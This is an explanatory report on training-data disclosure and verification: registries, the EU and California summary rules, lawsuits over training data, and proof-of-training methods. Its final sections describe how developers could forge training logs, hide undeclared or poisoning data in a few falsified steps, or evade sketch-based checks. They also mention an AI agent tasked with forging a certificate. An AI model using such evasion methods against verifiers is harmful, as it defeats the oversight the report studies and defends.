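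Fairly Trained's rule on sources is much stricter than that of China's filing standard, because scraped pages do not qualify simply because their owners failed to object. But the Chinese standard specifies how many contracts, licences and crawl records an assessor must sample, and Fairly Trained publishes nothing comparable. If a certified developer hid a folder of pirated novels, Fairly Trained would probably not find it unless the developer's own documents revealed it. The likely applicants are companies with little to hide. Anthropic could not qualify with the sources it lists for Claude Opus 5, which include general web crawls.

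### Bodies that call themselves registries

Several Western projects collect records under common rules, but the ones below do not take in developers' accounts of what they trained on.

AI Commons' *Provenance Registry* comes closest in name to a training-data provenance registry. Publishers record whether they allow AI training on their works, and libraries and archives record statements about the origin and consent status of particular works. A developer could use the registry to filter out a novelist's books before training, but it would not show the novelist whether the developer had done so. AI Commons names no staff or funders on the registry's page, so an overseer would want to find out who runs it before relying on it.

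Crovia describes itself as a registry of training-data documentation. It tracks 141 models from 70 organisations and keeps timestamped evidence of whether documentation exists. This evidence could help show that a developer had withdrawn or rewritten a disclosure, but the registry does not record the training data itself. Crovia also sells analysis of companies' regulatory exposure, and it is unclear who backs Crovia.

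Two other projects have features that a training-data registry could borrow. *CommonsDB* lists works in the public domain or under open licences and identifies each by a code derived from its content, so a checker could match a copy to its entry even if someone had renamed the file. *Mozilla Data Collective* hosted more than 470 datasets in April 2026 for communities that want to set terms for their use, and users must identify themselves to get access. The host should therefore be able to tell which accounts downloaded a dataset, which is similar to a Chinese exchange's record of buyers. A download doesn't prove that anyone trained on the data, however.

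The Data Provenance Initiative's *Data Provenance Explorer*, from the MIT Media Lab, is still the best independent record of the datasets it covers. Anyone can use it to search more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets by licence, source and creator. Researchers with no stake in selling the data filled in the entries, which is rare among the records in this section. However, the entries depend on volunteers and don't show which companies used a dataset.

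### Private licensing deals

All of these records omit the data that developers buy directly from publishers, news organisations and online platforms. Only the buyer and seller hold the contract, whereas in Shenzhen an exchange would also keep a copy, and no public register lists the sale. A press release may name the parties but omit which documents were delivered, or whether the developer may train on them or only quote them in its answers.

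Collective licences could create better records. Licensing bodies in the US and the UK have begun to offer AI licences that cover many publishers' works at once. Such a body would know which publishers had joined and which developers had paid, but not what the developers did with the texts.

When a developer buys training data in a private deal, the seller is probably the best source of evidence. A publisher has invoices and often a log of the files it delivered, and it has little reason to hide a lawful sale unless the contract requires secrecy. But an investigator has to know which publisher to ask, and the only list may be in the developer's own files.

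## Disclosure laws and inspection powers outside China

The EU and California now require developers to publish an outline of their training-data sources, which would otherwise appear only in internal files. The outlines are short, and officials do not routinely check them against the data. Most outsiders who have searched a large commercial developer's training data were its opponents in lawsuits.

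### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. Open-source developers have the same duty. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the provider must post it on its website by the day the model reaches the EU market. A provider that trains the model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially.

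The level of detail depends on the source, which the Commission explains as a way of protecting trade secrets.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link of each one that exceeds 3% of all public data of its type | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and the type (text, images and so on) | Sellers, titles and amounts |
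| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description | All other names |
| Pages it scraped | Crawler names, purposes and conduct; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| Its users' data | The products it came from, and the type | Amounts and dates |
| Synthetic data | Names of any generating models on the market; some information about others | Prompts and amounts |
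| Anything else, such as scanned books or paid annotators' work | A description in prose | Titles and suppliers |

The 3% rule would let a developer leave a dataset like Books3 unnamed. The 196,640 pirated books in Books3 would come to about 26 billion tokens at 100,000 words each. A developer that used eight trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 240 billion tokens, about nine times the size of Books3.

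Developers also choose one of three size bands for each type of data. The top band for text starts at ten trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would fall in the same band. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, finds that the questions about sources distinguish providers better than the size bands do. For Grok 4.5, xAI chose the top band for text, images, audio and video, and reported using every category of source in the template.

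For an author or a newspaper, the list of domains could be the most useful part. If a crawler took text from five million sites, the developer would have to name 500,000 of them, which would probably account for most of the text. A novelist's own website would most likely be left out. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, but they don't have to. The list also covers only pages that the developer scraped or had someone scrape for it. Text from Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the developer names the archive and not the sites.

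Small fine-tuning sets barely appear in the published summaries. The insecure code in the experiment that Singhal recounts would have added at most a few words to a general description. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model must publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make the company the provider of a new model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines set that threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely approaches.

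### What developers have published

Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found five summaries in an exhaustive search that ended on 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Open-source developers had complied first, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

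The AI Accountability Lab, which publishes the ongoing search, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after fines became possible, and 80 by early December. In August the lab could find only one Chinese summary, from MiniMax, but it has since graded others from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The lab gave DeepSeek's summary only a D+, but Europeans can read in it an account of DeepSeek-V4's training data that China's public list of filed models doesn't provide.

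The lab awards one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The best grades go mainly to small or publicly funded developers. Pleias, a French company, earned an A+ for both, and the Swiss Apertus model earned an A and an A+. Google's two graded summaries each earned a C+ and a C, slightly better than the grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that, by its preliminary assessment, need one. Google made 14 of them and IBM made four, even though IBM was the only company in the transparency index that named its licensed sources. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is also on the list, while GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary. Some models may be listed because of a disagreement about which models one summary can cover, since Google publishes a single summary for a whole model family.

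AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the problems the lab found in August. No provider had listed the domains it scraped, although the template requires it. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated snapshots they had used, so site owners could not look up whether those snapshots contained their pages. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which made it harder for site owners to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a step to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. The lab campaigns for fuller disclosure and grades the summaries by its own method, but anyone can check whether a list of domains is missing.

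### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, ask for corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a provider used any specific content, so the office could fine a provider for leaving out its domain list but would not look for a particular novel in the data.

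The AI Act also requires a confidential file that would be more useful to an auditor than the public summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. An annex to the Act requires this documentation to cover the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned, and filtered the data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models.

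Under Article 91, the Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. It can fine a provider for an incorrect answer. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and demand the access it needs to do so, including to source code. The evaluation provision doesn't mention access to training data. The Commission might argue that a search of the data counts as additional information, and a provider might reply that the Commission has ruled out such checks for summaries. Inspectors in China have a clearer basis for searching the data because the law requires developers to give them data as well as explanations.

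The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the Commission's ordinary powers over these models don't allow it to question staff or carry out inspections. It depends on what the provider sends. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore important, but the Commission would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a whistleblower or a lawsuit, to know that an answer was wrong.

In late August the Commission used its powers for the first time, asking more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The companies are in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, the requests went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions.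 A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined any company over a summary.

### California and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 has required public summaries since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that fine-tune another firm's model as well as to the original developer, as Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes, so it reaches many companies that the EU rule misses. It covers systems released since January 2022, whether free or paid, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-source models. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics:

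- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
- the kinds of data
- whether any of it is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
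- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Developers' published disclosures are very general. In its statement, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together and says collection began around 2018. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers what an illustrator could learn about whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not require a list of works.

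California's AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. An analysis for the legislature pointed to the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the California Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to enforce AB 2013. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, which is negligible for a large developer unless a court counts many violations.

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, so the courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it publish trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, xAI says, could show rivals what data to collect.

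California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts judge by a less demanding test, and that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published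 a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish the summaries remains in force.

California's best defence of AB 2013 is that the law requires only a summary general enough to reveal no trade secrets. Such a summary will rarely identify a dataset, so it gives an auditor little help. The case matters for registries because a ruling that applied strict scrutiny would threaten any American law that required detailed public entries. A confidential filing with a regulator would avoid most of the trade-secret objection, but AB 2013 provides only for publication.

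### The choices behind the data

Orr argues that more detail of the same kind would not solve the problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers discover pages or which they collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that crawler settings can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. People also build datasets by trial and error, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly. Readers can't see that anyone made choices, so nobody contests them.

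Developers answer that these choices are trade secrets, and the Commission largely accepts this. Its notice protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which is what Orr wants disclosed. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, takes a narrower view of trade secrets. It calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used and states that merely identifying other people's content does not reveal a trade secret.

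The Parliament's distinction seems sound for most of the data. A competitor gains nothing from learning that a developer used Common Crawl, and little from learning that it used a particular novel. It could gain a good deal from learning the filters, the proportions and the name of an obscure specialist archive. Regulators could see those details in confidence, but that would not meet Orr's aim of letting the public contest a choice. Orr also notes that copyright lawsuits encourage developers to be vague, since naming a source may give evidence to a future plaintiff.

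### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

Japan published a voluntary code on 25 August 2026, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title*. Providers that accept the code publish an overview of their models, training data and collection methods, and those that reject a principle should explain why. A rightsholder preparing legal action can give a provider the web address of a work and ask whether it trained on material from that address. Someone who generates an image or text and then finds an existing work that closely resembles it can ask a similar question.

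Being able to ask about a specific web address is closer to what a novelist needs than anything the EU or California requires. But the provider may answer that it can't tell, and Brinsa expects the firms that sign up to be those with the cleanest data. The government planned to start accepting notifications in autumn 2026 and to publish a list of participating providers.

Britain has no disclosure duty, and its government has not promised one. In its August reply to Phelan's petition, the government said it was reviewing what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. Canada closed a consultation on AI transparency in September. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), a submission by a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposes a law that would cover the works included in training data.

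### Inspection by court order

American lawsuits can give more access to training data than any of these summaries. Each side in a civil case can make the other hand over relevant evidence before trial, and several plaintiffs have used this process, called discovery, to get access to training data. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI in California, the parties agreed in 2024 that inspectors would work in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. Inspectors could not bring phones or cameras, or copy the data into their notes.

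The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, searched the training data under a different arrangement. OpenAI gave its experts two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the search. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the news publishers' lawyers wrote that the team had searched for more than 150 hours since the start of that month. They wrote that OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that showed where the copied articles had been. The lawyers did not suggest that the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested.

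Whoever caused it, the episode shows a weakness in letting the inspected company host the inspection. An official would want the search programs and results on a machine that the developer couldn't alter. An inspector looking for unspecified hazardous material would also need many more hours than the publishers, who were searching for their own articles and knew what they looked like.

Discovery can't recover data that a developer has already discarded. In a related case that authors brought in New York, it emerged that OpenAI had deleted two datasets made up of books from LibGen, a pirate library, in 2022. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. A rule requiring developers to keep their training data, or at least a fingerprint and a description of it, would have left less to dispute.

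The fullest public account of a developer's book collection came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the piracy case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site. It later bought millions of printed books, removed the bindings and scanned the pages. A reader could not have reconstructed this history from model cards and dataset pages.

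Anthropic's settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each, and claimants could search a list of them. An author could therefore learn that her book had been in one of the pirate libraries, but not which model, if any, had trained on it, because Anthropic had kept a general library and drawn different selections from it for training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

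Court inspections tend to be accurate because a party that lies to a court risks heavy sanctions. But they only cover data that someone sues over. Copyright owners have money at stake and can afford experts. Nobody has an equivalent reason to sue over virus data, and a lawsuit would rarely be worth the cost for a user whose chats a company used without permission. Protective orders also keep most of the results secret, so a regulator usually learns only what appears in a ruling.

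### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models built on data they had improperly collected or used. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the face data and any models or algorithms it had developed with that data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar deletion requirement in 2023 over its use of face recognition in shops.

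These orders treat a model as a product of its data, so a company can't delete the data and keep the model trained on it. They are settlements with companies that had only a few narrow models, so it was fairly easy to work out what to delete. A large language model trains on thousands of sources, and its developer may use it to generate synthetic data for the next one. If a regulator found that a company had trained on chats without permission, an order covering everything derived from them might include every model the company had released since.

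Regulators would probably hesitate to go that far with a service that hundreds of millions of people use. Still, the threat gives developers a reason to keep records of each training run. A company with records of which models used the data might lose only one of them, whereas a company without such records would find it hard to prove that any of its models had not used the data. The FTC would also find it hard to check that the company had obeyed, since it relies heavily on the company's own account of what it deleted.

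### Presuming that a work was used

European claimants don't have discovery on the American scale, and a case before the EU's Court of Justice illustrates the result. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice several questions, two of them about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, a non-binding adviser's opinion, Szpunar (2026) calls those two questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar was willing to presume, however, that the chatbot had used the articles to compose its answers, a use that leaves traces in the output.

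Several legislators want to help copyright claimants by reversing the burden of proof. Under the European Parliament's proposal, a provider that was not fully transparent would be presumed to have used the copyrighted work in question. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence, but it would pay the claimant's reasonable costs if it lost. The Parliament suggests that the EU's intellectual property office could act as a trusted intermediary, telling rightsholders when a developer had used their work and assessing whether developers complied. An office that received itemised lists and notified the people named in them would be a training-data registry for copyright.

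The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) promises only to explore further ways for rightsholders to get information. It also reports that the Commission is finishing a study of a registry of rights reservations, which would use content-based fingerprints to identify works whose owners object to AI training. Developers could use the registry to avoid those works, but owners could not use it to find out which works developers had used. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reports that 11 governments called on the Commission in November to propose new legislation.

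France has gone furthest. Its Senate took up a bill after talks between rightsholders and AI companies failed (Sénat, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*) and passed it on 8 April 2026. The vote was unanimous (*De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition*, 2026, an editorial in a French legal weekly). The lower house's culture committee left the text unchanged in June (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026).

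The French presumption would apply once a single indication made it plausible that a provider had used a work. *Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) described this standard of proof as particularly low for a rule with such large consequences and proposed requiring a body of serious and consistent indications. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers that met the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected that amendment, which would have let a developer escape the presumption by publishing a summary that couldn't show whether the developer had used the work.

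The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. A developer that didn't comply would face a rebuttable presumption that it had copied the work. A House bill that Adam Schiff introduced in 2024 came closer to a registry. It would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a system, and the office would have kept these notices in a public database. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

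A presumption that a work was used in training would give developers a reason to keep records. To rebut it, a developer would have to show that the work was absent, which requires a complete copy of the data, a search that the court trusts, and proof that this was the data it trained on. A company that had thrown its data away would probably lose. The burden would be unfair to a small firm that had fine-tuned someone else's model and never had access to the original data, unless the law directed the claim at the original developer. Singhal's proposal to make secretive developers prove that their models did not cause a harm relies on the same incentive. The French and European proposals, however, cover only copyright and would not reveal pathogen data.

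### China and the West side by side

Chinese officials review a developer's account of its data before launch and publish almost none of it. In the EU and California, the public sees a summary at launch, and officials may ask questions afterwards. The Chinese standard also prescribes minimum samples of the data and its paperwork, which neither Western law does. The EU template requires developers to publish the names of their main public sources, which no Chinese rule does. A developer such as DeepSeek, which operates in China and the West, has to produce both kinds of record, and an overseer with access to both could check them for contradictions.

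The penalties in the table are those for a false record.

| Record | Who files | Who checks | Is a model named? | Who may see it | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese registration certificate | Whoever claims rights in the dataset, voluntarily | The registration agency, from a description, a sample and proof of source | No | Anyone can see the main facts; investigators can see the file | No fine in the guidelines; the applicant compensates anyone harmed |
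| Chinese model filing | The provider of a public AI service | Provincial and national internet regulators, from documents and tests of the model | Yes | Officials; the public list leaves out the training data | Warning, correction order or suspension, and penalties under the data and cybersecurity laws |
| Western voluntary records | Dataset creators, hosting sites or developers | Usually nobody | Rarely, except in a bill of materials | Usually anyone | None specific to the record |
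| EU summary | The model's provider | The AI Office, for correct completion but not for individual works | Yes | Anyone; the AI Office can request a fuller confidential file | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California summary | The developer, including firms that substantially modify a model | Nobody routinely; the state can sue | The system, though OpenAI groups all of its systems together | Anyone | None in AB 2013; probably up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |

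## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded data

A fully accurate dataset record is still not evidence of what a model was trained on. The developer may never have used the dataset, or may have also used others that it did not record. The records described so far do not rule out either possibility, even when they name a model.

Only the training run connects the data to the model, so the evidence has to come from the run. Every method researchers have proposed for collecting it requires the developer to save something before or during training. If the developer saved nothing, an inspector can only test the finished model, for example with membership inference, which guesses from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data.

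### Fixing the dataset in advance

All the methods start with fingerprints (also called hashes), short codes that change whenever a file does. With a good modern hashing method, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same code. If a whole dataset has only one fingerprint, an inspector has to process all of the data to check a single document, but a hash tree avoids this.

Suppose a dataset consists of four files: a novel, a news archive, some forum posts and a code library.

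1. The developer computes a fingerprint of each file, giving H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. It joins H1 to H2 and computes the fingerprint of the pair, H12. It does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. It joins H12 to H34 and computes one last fingerprint, the top hash.

Changing a comma in the novel changes H1, H12 and the top hash. To prove that the forum posts were in the dataset, the developer gives the inspector the posts, H4 and H12. She computes H3 from the posts, combines it with H4 to get H34, and then combines H12 with H34. If the result matches the top hash, the posts were in the dataset, and she has not seen the other three files. This proof requires two hashes besides the top hash for a dataset of four files, and only about 30 for a billion files.

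Publishing a top hash commits the developer to one version of the dataset. If the developer does this before training, it cannot later present a cleaner dataset as the one it had prepared. A hash published after training proves only that the dataset existed by the publication date. A registry could receive and date these hashes very cheaply, since each is a few dozen characters long. Chinese registration agencies already accept an optional fingerprint.

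Proving that a file is absent takes more work. The inspector can search all the files, or the developer can sort the fingerprints and show that the two that would come just before and after the missing one are next to each other in the list. Both methods rule out only an exact copy, so a copy with one extra space would go undetected.

A commitment also leaves the main question open, because the training program may have read from other files.

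### Replaying parts of the run

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a small batch of data. Anyone who has the parameters from before a step, the batch and the settings can redo that step and should get the same new parameters, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a method of proof. The developer keeps intermediate copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and a log of the data used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the logged data and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Jia and colleagues designed the method for ownership disputes and outsourced training, to show that someone had done the work, so they defended against cheats who would use less computation than honest training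 takes. But a developer that wants to hide its data has already done the training, and can use more computation to produce a false log.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge these logs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two. A forger can choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the finished model, or construct artificial data that pushes the parameters in a chosen direction. The remedy is to make the developer commit to its random seed and data order in advance, so that it can't choose either to suit a false log.

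Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs no retraining. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measured this effect by subtracting the model's error on the text from its average error on texts kept out of training. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the difference was usually largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the text, and then faded. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint came from training on the data listed in the log.

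The verifier can also use the test to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. It measures how much the model improved on each text between two checkpoints, then finds the level of improvement that 10% of the texts kept out of training fall below. Skipped texts should fall below that level at about the same rate, so if only 2% of the claimed training texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of them.

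These checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original computation, while a government that reran every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. But the verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, so the developer has to trust the verifier with its secrets. Choi and colleagues also accept that any check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents.

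A worse problem for an overseer is that the memorisation test checks for claimed data that is missing from training, not for undeclared data that was added. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried the test on runs with undeclared text added and found that it could not reliably detect it.

### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma keep the idea of replay but avoid storing a full set of parameters for every step, which is impractical for large models. Their software runs alongside the training program and writes an entry for each step, containing:

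- a fingerprint of the batch of data
- fingerprints of the parameters before and after the step
- fingerprints, before and after, of the optimiser's state, meaning the running figures that the program uses to size its adjustments
- the result of a replay, if the software selected that step for one

Each entry includes a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a single-use key, so nobody can later rewrite an entry without detection. The model's state after one step must also match its state before the next, so a developer that trained on extra data between two recorded steps would break the match.

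Hashing all the parameters at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies each parameter matrix by a much narrower random matrix and hashes the product, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Some changes to the parameters cancel out in the multiplication and leave the sketch unchanged, but they prove that such changes cannot be confined to a few parameters. If the sketch keeps 20 numbers for each row of a matrix, a change that leaves it the same has to alter at least 21 entries in every row it touches.

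After recording a step's result, the software uses a hash of the record so far to determine whether to replay that step, so the developer can't predict which steps will be replayed. The replay uses a frozen copy of the training step that the developer committed to at the start. The software also measures the size of that copy, because a developer could otherwise hide data in it.

In their tests, Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of training steps. They swapped, added and removed training text, and the system almost always caught changes that earlier research suggests are large enough to poison a model. They measured the added time and memory on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2.02 billion, on two GPUs (the chips that do the training), each step took at most 1.19 times as long and the run used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Nobody has tried the system on the largest models,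 which are hundreds of times bigger.

The replays run on the developer's own machines, and the outside verifier only checks the finished certificate, which she can do on a single processor core. But she has to trust the recording software, even though the developer controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage. Liu and Sharma scramble the core of the recording software and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. They chose scrambling for speed, though their design would also work with a cryptographic proof instead. As a light test, they gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed. This is weak evidence that a company with months to try and a model worth billions would fail too.

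### What the certificate can show

What an outsider can check depends on what the developer publishes.

| Published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Data, training method and finished parameters | The declared training set, and whether a particular text was in it |
| Finished parameters only | Whether a text she already has, such as a test question, was kept out of training |
| Only an online service | Nothing, because she cannot match the model to the certificate |

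A novelist could use the certificate in the middle row to look for passages from her book. The certificate holds a hash for every short run of consecutive tokens in the training data, so her search would work even if the developer had split the book up or removed the chapter headings. She would not find paraphrased passages. A rival could presumably use the same hashes to test guesses about the developer's private data, which developers may dislike.

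Liu and Sharma's public website compares the hashes in each certificate with a central store of known text collections, and shows how much of the training text matches and which collections it matches. A registry could do the same if it held such hashes for its registered datasets. It could report, for example, that 80% of a model's training text matched registered data and 20% did not. An overseer would then know how much of the text remained to be explained, which she cannot learn from any certificate or summary today.

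An online service could move out of the bottom row if a regulator had the power to demand its parameters in confidence, because the regulator could then check for itself whether they match the certificate.

### The chance of catching a false step

If the software replays a share p of the steps, a single false step goes undetected with probability 1 − p. If the developer falsifies k steps, all of them go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 300, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

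| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% of steps replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 70 | 51% | 97% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

A developer would try to hide its data in as few steps as possible. For example, it could pack the 18,000 boat-repair questions from BoatFix QA, an invented dataset, into about 70 steps of 256 questions each and falsify those steps. If an overseer replayed 1% of all steps, the developer would have an even chance of escaping detection. Spreading the questions through a long run would make detection more likely, because the developer would have to falsify every step that contained one. Fine-tuning runs are short, so an overseer could ask for replays of a much larger share of their steps without using much compute.

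The formula assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. A developer with 300 false steps would escape detection about one time in twenty, so it could repeat the run until it succeeded. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma's protocol gives each attempt a one-time number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. But large runs also crash for innocent reasons, and any allowance for crashes would give a dishonest developer some extra attempts.

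The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step, but Liu and Sharma's worst-case proof guarantees less. Each replay compares the sketch, the optimiser's full state and one parameter chosen at random. Training on different data would normally change the optimiser's state, so the 95% should hold for an ordinary cheat. A more skilful cheat might keep that state correct and change only the parameters, in ways that the sketch misses. A replay would then expose the false step only if the randomly chosen parameter was one of those changed. If each false step changed 1% of the parameters, 300 of them would carry only about a 3% risk of discovery.

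Such an attack may achieve little. Liu and Sharma took an honestly trained model of 100 million parameters and adjusted it towards unwanted outputs, using only changes that the sketch should miss. They could not shift its behaviour meaningfully without triggering the check or damaging its ordinary performance. They tested this only on the finished model, not with a long series of small changes during training.

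### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an overseer check a training run without seeing the data or trusting software on the developer's machines. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one in which a party proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about the model or the data. The developer publishes the top hash of its data and a commitment to the finished parameters, then computes a proof that the training procedure, run on that data, produces those parameters. If the cryptography is sound, a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

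These proofs usually hide the data and the model but reveal the training method, because the verifier has to know which procedure the developer claims to have followed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is often a trade secret too.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Most proof systems work in exact whole-number arithmetic and turn every multiplication into a set of equations. A single training step on a large model involves an enormous number of multiplications, and a run repeats the step many thousands of times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised and that each step depends on the one before, which makes training much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model.

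*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) notes that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards. It concludes that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

Their own system instead proves what score a finished model gets on a test text. The developer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the text, then proves the score. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, this took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't depend on how long training lasted, and it doesn't show what the developer trained on. An unusually good score on a particular text would only hint that the model had memorised it.

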